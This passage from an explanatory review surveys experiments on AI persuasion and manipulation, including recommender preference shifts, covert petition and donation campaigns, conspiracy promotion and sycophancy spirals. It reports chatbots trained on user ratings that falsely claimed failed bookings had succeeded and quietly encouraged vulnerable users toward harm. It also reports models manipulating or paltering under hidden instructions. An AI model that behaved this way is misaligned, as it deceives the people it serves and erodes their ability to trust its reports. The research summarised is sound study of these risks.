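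The adversary did this mostly by timing the wins. It assigned wins to the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was likely to miss them. For a player who tended to try the other square once and then go back, it placed the other square's wins right after each visit. When a player moved away from the target, it assigned wins to the target more often for a while.

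The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90%) and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. It placed more of them towards the end, where people tended to make more mistakes. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly careful players.

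The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the human "investor" received 20 units and could send some to a "trustee", played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary was built to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds, even when investments were small, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a trustee that repaid at random. The same method can also steer people towards a fair result. Another version was built to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in games with 155 investors.

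The first game is the most informative about what players could know. They saw only whether the square they had chosen paid, so even a suspicious player couldn't have checked how the adversary had timed the wins on the other square. In the trust game, investors saw every repayment and could at least notice the decline. The results show that people can be steered by a process they can't see. But Dezfouli and colleagues measured choices, errors and earnings, so their results don't show how many players sensed that something was wrong.

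The experiments were much simpler than steering someone's life. Few people care whether they press left or right, so the adversary had no existing preference to overcome. It controlled all the feedback, which came immediately. The players had no friends to consult and only cents at stake, and nobody tested whether they still preferred the target square the next day. An AI trying to turn someone into a campaigner would have to deal with feedback delayed by months, hundreds of possible actions and the influence of everyone else in the person's life. It would also lack the records of hundreds of other people facing the same choices in the same order.

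### Steering that nobody intended

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to steer people's choices. A system trained for another goal can also learn to steer people if doing so raises its score.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how programs that choose what to show people online can steer them. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because there is more material to match them. A program that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to change what its users like.

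In an invented example, whether a video recommendation program changes a user's tastes depends on how far ahead it looks. The user gets 0.5 units of enjoyment from every woodworking video. Celebrity gossip gives her only 0.3 at first, but each gossip video raises that by 0.1, up to 0.9. A program that maximizes her total enjoyment over two videos will show her woodworking, which gives 1.0 units against 0.7 for gossip. If it looks ten videos ahead, it will show her gossip, which gives 6.9 against 5.0. Nobody told the program to change her tastes, and its score doesn't record that it has.

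In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a program that maximised long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards the same point. A program that maximised only short-term engagement did this to a lesser degree, so banning long-term planning wouldn't remove the effect. The researchers compared both programs' effects with how preferences would naturally drift if users saw random items. Penalising departures from this drift reduced the manipulation. However, the users were all simulated, and the researchers write that nobody had yet measured how much such influence occurs in practice.

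Chatbots can acquire a similar incentive from ratings, because developers commonly train them to produce answers that people rate highly. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) explains that chatbots may learn to validate users' beliefs because validation feels good to the raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this incentive could change a model's behavior by repeatedly retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

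In one setting the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, and tended to give better ratings later if they had done it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead.

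When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot also learned to identify those users from clues about their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear) showed no change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

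These results show that manipulation can emerge without the developer intending it, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setup unrealistic. The chatbot also did not learn long plans. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to change that.

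More recent work suggests that steering can build up over a long conversation even if the chatbot never looks beyond its next reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round, she gives an opinion, the chatbot replies with one fact, and she updates her belief. With probability *π*, the chatbot chooses whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just given. Otherwise, it chooses a true fact at random.

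Each fact in the simulation is fairly weak evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, but twelve more facts for one answer than for the other are enough to move a user from complete uncertainty to 99% confidence (1.5¹² ≈ 130). In 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds each, the share of users who ended up 99% confident of the false answer rose from almost none when *π* was zero to half when *π* was one. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts the real value of *π* for leading models at 50% to 70%.

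Limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduced these spirals but didn't eliminate them. The chatbot chose between two facts in each round, each with a 40% chance of supporting the false answer. The chance that at least one did was therefore 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the chatbot could usually find a true fact to support a mistaken user. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial one. The truthful sycophant caused more spirals among these informed users than the one that made things up, probably because it is harder to notice that true facts have been selectively presented than that claims have been invented.

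Real users may be less alert than the users in these models. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and mostly didn't notice the difference.

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot aims only to agree with users, so it can't steer them toward a particular belief. With *π* at one, half of the users became convinced of the truth and half of the falsehood, depending on which opinion they voiced first. A chatbot like this could turn Ruth's passing thought about a campaign into a conviction, but it would do the same for her neighbour's thought that the pool should close.

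### Limits on planning through people

A planner with a particular destination must predict how people will respond, and its model of them may be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got an artificial player modelled on humans to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but got real people to choose it only 70% of the time. It therefore lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance, perhaps because the new players came from a different pool of people. The loss was far larger with the wrong kind of model: an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm led that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but led the artificial player there only 58.1% of the time.

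We can also expect such losses because the planner's search for the actions that work best on its model can lead to situations that never occurred in the data, where the model's predictions are mostly guesses. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. The problem would be worse for a plan to get people to do things they have never done before.

Language models can also serve as the model of the person, because they can play a described individual in almost any situation, though so far they do this unevenly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that they are unreliable substitutes for human users in tests of AI agents, partly because they are too polite. When they were told to limit words such as "please" and "sorry", 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty category. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with recorded ones, and finds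 that some simulators kept asking for extra work, such as another round of checks, that the real person never requested. These studies concern customers and programmers in short exchanges, where the person wants something definite. It is presumably harder to predict how someone will respond to an idea that could occupy them for months.

Forecast errors also accumulate. Suppose a planner tracks how committed someone is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each week something unforeseen moves the person by about 5 points in either direction. If these surprises are independent and their effects last, a forecast 25 weeks ahead will typically be wrong by 5 × √25 = 25 points. If people tend to return to their habits, so that only 90% of each deviation survives into the next week, the error levels off at about 11 points. But if deviations grow by 10% a week, as when a new friend leads to a new job, the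 typical error after 25 weeks exceeds the 100-point scale.

A planner can avoid most of this by learning each week where the person stands. It then has to forecast only one week ahead, and the error stays near 5 points. A chatbot that people talk to every day has this advantage over a pamphlet. But the chatbot sees only what people tell it, and a correction comes too late if the person has already resigned from the campaign. People also learn from others. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) models a persuader who can neither see nor control the receiver's other sources of information, and who has to infer their influence from what the receiver does over many rounds. The method assumes that those sources stay the same, which is unlikely in a town with a local newspaper.

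Some plans don't need to predict what each person will do. A petition can rely on an average, such as the 60 extra signatures in the earlier example. But a plan that needs a particular councillor to change her vote in June can't rely on an average, because it depends on what one person does.

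## Experiments on changing beliefs

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered choices that few people care about, whereas researchers who test chatbots try to change opinions that people hold on subjects such as taxation, immigration and presidential candidates. Early studies suggested that language models did this about as well as humans. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found the models more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be chance. The average person who heard from a model was more persuaded than about 51% of those who heard from a human. The result held when the researchers included only peer-reviewed studies.

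The format of the tests may be part of the reason. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment from spring 2024 with 25,982 Americans, participants read at most one message of 150 to 250 words, written by one of 24 models or by human researchers. They couldn't raise objections and get a reply.

### Conversations against single messages

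Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the two formats directly. Their three experiments, later published in *Science*, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, talked for two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to win them over to a particular position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

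A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model by about 10. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. These figures, which the paper calls percentage points, measure how far the average answer moved along the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. A typical conversation in the trial moved opinion by 9.4 points, so someone who began at 35 would end up at about 44, still mildly opposed.

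Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. The Berkman Klein Center's 2025 summary, which has the same title, describes four preregistered experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted support for candidates by much more than political advertising usually does. According to the summary, the researchers concluded that such dialogues can "meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" under different electoral systems.

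The participants in Lin and colleagues' trial knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). So a chatbot can change minds, even about an election, without hiding its aim. The trial can't show how much further the chatbot would have shifted the views of people who thought it was neutral.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a larger model and giving it information about the listener each increased persuasion less than two simpler methods did. Many people had expected larger models to be more persuasive, and information about the listener to make them more persuasive still.

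Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, though the researchers believe they are equal in scale. The versions differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text.

Burtell and Woodside had suggested that an AI could draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. Hackenburg and colleagues built roughly this in their own post-training. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older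 version of GPT-4o. Large commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations produced no clear gain.

The other effective method was changing the model's instructions. The team tried eight, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for "be as persuasive as you can". Deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values, are well regarded among human campaigners, but both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

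Personalisation added 0.4 points. In some conditions the model received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. In others, it or its scoring model received nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. No variant added more than a point. This is good evidence against the fear that a model with a short profile of a voter can find the one argument that works on them. It is weaker evidence about Barnes's companion bot, which would have a relationship with the listener and would know what they had confided over months.

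The successful methods all increased information density, the number of checkable claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about one every 20 seconds in an average conversation of nine minutes.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the 500 conversations that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

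The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It is more likely that models made false claims because they were pushed to make many claims and ran out of accurate ones.

These results make rational persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. Nobody can check a new claim every 20 seconds, so people who respond to the facts are in practice trusting whoever supplies them, even if they could in principle check each one.

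### AI against trained persuaders

By late 2025 it was clear that chatbots could change opinions, but most comparisons had been with ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for humans who were more persuasive than chatbots. In the first three of their four studies, British participants discussed one of ten policies by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with either a person or a leading AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

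The first group of persuaders were random laypeople. For the second, the researchers invited the best performers in a four-round tournament they had held among 1,154 people before the first study. The third were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let them choose the ten policies and paid them for about eight hours of research. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders in every group but the first could win up to £1,000.

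| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill helps, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as random laypeople did. But no human group matched the AI, and neither did any individual in the first two studies once the researchers had allowed for chance. Among participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

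The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying their AI opponent. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. After about eight hours of this coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could have been due to chance. In the same study, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

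Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly was more effective. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

This is the best evidence so far about the cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the AI's output instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as much as those for enjoyment and feeling understood. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across the groups and models in the first two studies.

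The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Going by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. Either a claim is more persuasive when a person makes it, or the debaters were doing something else that worked. The experiment also changed speed, length and number of claims together. If a large number of claims does persuade, the data can't show whether that's because each adds a little, because one of them is likely to suit the listener, or because a long list simply looks like a strong case.

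The earlier *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked a model's advantage over paid laypeople to another possible cause, its use of maximisers (words that express complete certainty). Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI in their 2026 data used fewer such words than its human opponents, so its advantage there must have had another source.

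If an AI's advantage comes mostly from the volume of facts it can present, it should lose much of that advantage when it works through a person. Kokotajlo's "coach", which advises someone on what to say to a friend, still has to wait for that person to type or speak. A resident who addresses a council meeting has only three minutes. Such a proxy may give the AI other advantages, such as local standing, but the AI can't overwhelm the councillors with facts.

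Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also didn't ask participants which they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Some participants must have wondered whether a partner that could write 294 words in a second was human. Participants rated the slowed AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it persuaded them less. So the AI's lead doesn't seem to have depended on passing for a person.

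### Arguing for something false

Reasonable people disagree about the policies in these trials, and a model that argues for one side may improve someone's understanding. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can persuade people just as well of something that is probably false.

In four experiments, researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The researchers' automated fact-checks classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

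The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. It raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o did about the same in the second experiment and hardly ever refused. One participant initially gave a 49% chance to the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. During the conversation the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power", and afterwards gave the theory a 99% chance.

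In the first experiment, the true case, against the theory, had one advantage over the false case for it: it more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. Of the people who heard the true case, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the false one. The false case more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it than that it was certainly true.

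Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that some information might be inaccurate. Even so, they rated the model's arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against. They thought the model no more biased when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. Similarly, in the 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. People who can't spot false claims have little chance of working out from the conversation alone that someone has told the model to mislead them.

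In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for the theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against stayed at 11.0. It didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the facts it began to present led it to argue against the theory. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment separately, but it repeated the second experiment's design with one change to the instructions.

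The remaining 4.6 points came mostly from true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true facts to create a false impression. The prosecutor did the same when he chose a test that every defendant would fail. A fact-checker might find no errors in a conversation that relies on paltering.

The last experiment tested four newer models with their developers' safeguards in place. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to do this. That helps people who use GPT-5.2, but anyone who wants to spread a falsehood can pick a different model.

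Correction worked well. After the conversations in favour of a theory in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the second AI had both the transcript and the first one's secret instructions. People who never learn that an AI misled them have no reason to look for a correction, and few could find one so specific to what they had been told.

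### How much of the change lasts

Costello and colleagues measured belief only during the session. The other trials went back to their participants.

In the first experiment of the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in the other, 42%. These figures cover only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the effects of the more persuasive versions in the later experiments lasted equally well. According to the summary in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect in the *Nature* trial remained after more than a month.

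The 2026 studies have the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 participants, about two-thirds of the total, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

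Most of the change in belief seems to fade early, and the rest fades slowly. If it shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but the 2026 follow-up found 14% after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and issues.

A lasting shift of two points on a 100-point scale is real but small. Someone who started at 50 would move to 63 on the day of the conversation and fall back to 52 by the following spring. The change in opinion from one conversation is therefore unlikely, by itself, to keep a person committed to a cause for months. An AI with a long-term plan would have to talk to them again, or soon get them to do something that would keep them involved, such as joining a group. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

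### Paid attention and stated opinions

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part in a study and was paid for it. In the 2025 trial, people carried on for seven exchanges on average when two would have earned them the same fee, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. But they had already set aside the time. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan dinner may not stay for 14 minutes and 37 facts about housing policy, and if persuasion depends on the number of facts, leaving early would reduce the effect.

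The conversations were also in writing and between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't use their voices or facial expressions, as canvassers usually can, and the interface kept them from pasting in prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. For the same reason, the trials may underestimate how persuasive an AI could be after earning someone's trust over a year.

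The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they measured opinions more than conduct. The first three of the 2026 studies recorded only where people placed themselves on a scale. In the fourth, the AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

The last conspiracy experiment shows why one can't assume that people will act on a changed belief. Before and after the conversation, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually sent the posts. When the model argued against the theory, belief fell and the share of people who would publish a post supporting it dropped by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief rose by 23 points, but the share willing to support it in public rose by only 9 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical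 significance. Participants may have been more careful about what they would say publicly under their own names than about what they would tell a researcher.

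## Experiments on getting people to act

Costello and colleagues' participants only drafted posts that nobody sent. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave people real petitions to sign. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with leading AI models about causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, the treatment of breeding pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. The models had instructions to get the person to sign a petition without revealing this aim. Conversations averaged about seven minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

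To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The later experiment tried new persuasion strategies, but these probably don't explain the whole increase. In both experiments, the model gave facts about the issue in one version, and the effect of that version also rose, from about 12 points to about 16. The later experiment also used some newer models and two new causes that more people considered important.

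These effects match or exceed many of those found for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is loose, because the earlier studies varied widely and a canvasser in the street first has to get people to stop. The control group also didn't discuss the petition at all, so a neutral conversation about it might have produced some of the effect by getting people to think about the cause for seven minutes.

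### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that change minds most also produce the most action, as they would if attitudes were a good guide to action. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment, it was 0.18.

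These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on few data points. With eight strategies, the 95% range runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In 2025, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 points. In 2026, the factual approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Conversations that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more, but did not produce more signatures. Information density, which is associated with AI's lead in changing beliefs, therefore seems to matter much less for getting people to act.

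About 1,000 people took part in the test of each strategy in 2026. Facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values through small promises to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. Four approaches had effects between those of the factual approach and the pledge:

- stirring up empathy and outrage
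- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- asking them to imagine regretting it if they did nothing
- showing them what an individual's action can achieve

The largest effect, 23.7 points, came from models that had descriptions of all these strategies and could choose among them during the conversation. The differences between strategies are larger than chance would readily produce, but every strategy had at least two-thirds of the largest effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the harder problem may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

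### People who already agreed

Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who did. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the researchers checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had little room to move up the attitude scale.

The petition experiments are good evidence that a conversation can move someone like Ruth to a small first step. She would not have started a campaign that spring because it had not occurred to her that she could. But the experiments give little reason to think that an AI could lead someone to act if they would otherwise refuse because they disagree, as a neighbour who wants the pool closed would.

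An AI with a long plan could often avoid people like the neighbour by looking for someone who already wants what the next step would achieve, unless that step is a decisive one, such as the councillors' vote.

An AI's influence may also be harder to notice when people act on a belief they already held. Ruth can truthfully explain her campaign by saying she has swum there since she was six. Someone whose opinion had reversed after a conversation would have more reason to ask what had happened. The petition experiments did not test this.

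### Money for charity

In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation of about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

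The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised 21.3p more, over three times the canvassers' gain. The AI's lead of 14.7p is fairly certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4p. The ratio is less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave about 13p more on average.

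It is less clear why the AI did better. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on every method the researchers asked about, including helping them plan to donate, leading them towards a commitment and stirring their emotions. Because the AI scored higher on all of them, the ratings may only show that people felt convinced. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI in this study, so it's unknown whether speed and length gave the AI its advantage, as they apparently did in the policy debates.

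AI has only a small advantage over human writers when it just writes a short appeal. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 1,300 Americans saw posts for six charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts by GPT-4.5 drew slightly more money than posts by people.

### Does manipulation produce more action?

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know how well AI could persuade. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues compared one-sided information cards with a model that had a covert goal. They also tested whether the model, Gemini 3 Pro, gets people to act more if it manipulates them. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

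The participants, from the UK, the US and India, each took part in one of three settings:

- *Public policy*: they could agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus, worth £3 in the UK, to a campaign group.
- *Finance*: they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and invest a further £1 bonus, which might double or halve.
- *Health*: they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to see an adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial supply lasting a few days.

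The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this only at the end. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of how many people took each action.

| Action | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Asked for a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
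| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only the increases in signing and investing are too large to be easily explained by chance. The petition always matched the opinion the participant held by then, and the bonus went into the mix of funds the participant had chosen. So this experiment, too, mostly tested whether people would act on a view they held, although in some cases the AI had just changed that view.

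The supplement trial comes closest to testing a purchase, and the AI had almost no effect. That result may not apply to other products. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to buy things.

The AI had its largest effects in finance. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the AI's goal, over 60% switched, compared with 35% of those who read cards that opposed their choice. In health, the AI instructed not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

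Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to take the actions in the policy and health settings, although their existing views strengthened less often. These comparisons combine the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards, so they don't show whether the AI influenced Indian participants more.

### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation made almost no difference to how many people signed, but it did help in some other cases. On health, for example, 55% of people switched to the other supplement when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it was told not to deceive them.

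The link is weak partly because a simple count of tactics adds together tactics associated with opposite results, which can cancel out. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information.

The tactics may not have caused those results. A model may use guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. Another AI model identified the tactics, and its errors could also weaken the measured link between tactics and results. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

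The results mean that a conversation with few obvious tricks can be as effective as one with many, which makes a covert aim harder to detect. An AI that honestly tells Ruth how another town saved its pool may be as likely to get her to sign something as one that makes her feel guilty.

AI companies disagree about whether to track manipulation as a separate severe risk. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it used an earlier round of this research in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2025. Experiments like these can't settle the disagreement, because they show what people do with a bonus of a few pounds, and the policies are about severe harm.

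### Following an adviser that keeps being wrong

A long plan depends on people continuing to listen after some of the advice turns out to be bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then checked whether students accepted its answer to the fifth question.

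In the most demanding version, the student had already answered the fifth question correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who were told the correct answer after each discussion, the adviser changed the minds of 67% if it had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Students who were not told the answers did not become warier of an adviser that had been wrong. It persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for one that had been right, a difference that could be due to chance.

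Conversation made the adviser much more persuasive. When it only stated an answer, fewer than 20% of the students who got no feedback accepted it. Students seemed to trust the adviser from the start, and their trust fell only when feedback showed its mistakes.

Students who noticed the adviser's mistakes couldn't tell why it made them. In another version with feedback, students who had seen the adviser fail repeatedly thought it was about equally likely to be making honest errors or to have been told to mislead them. Bad advice may therefore lead people to stop listening to an AI even if they don't discover its hidden aim.

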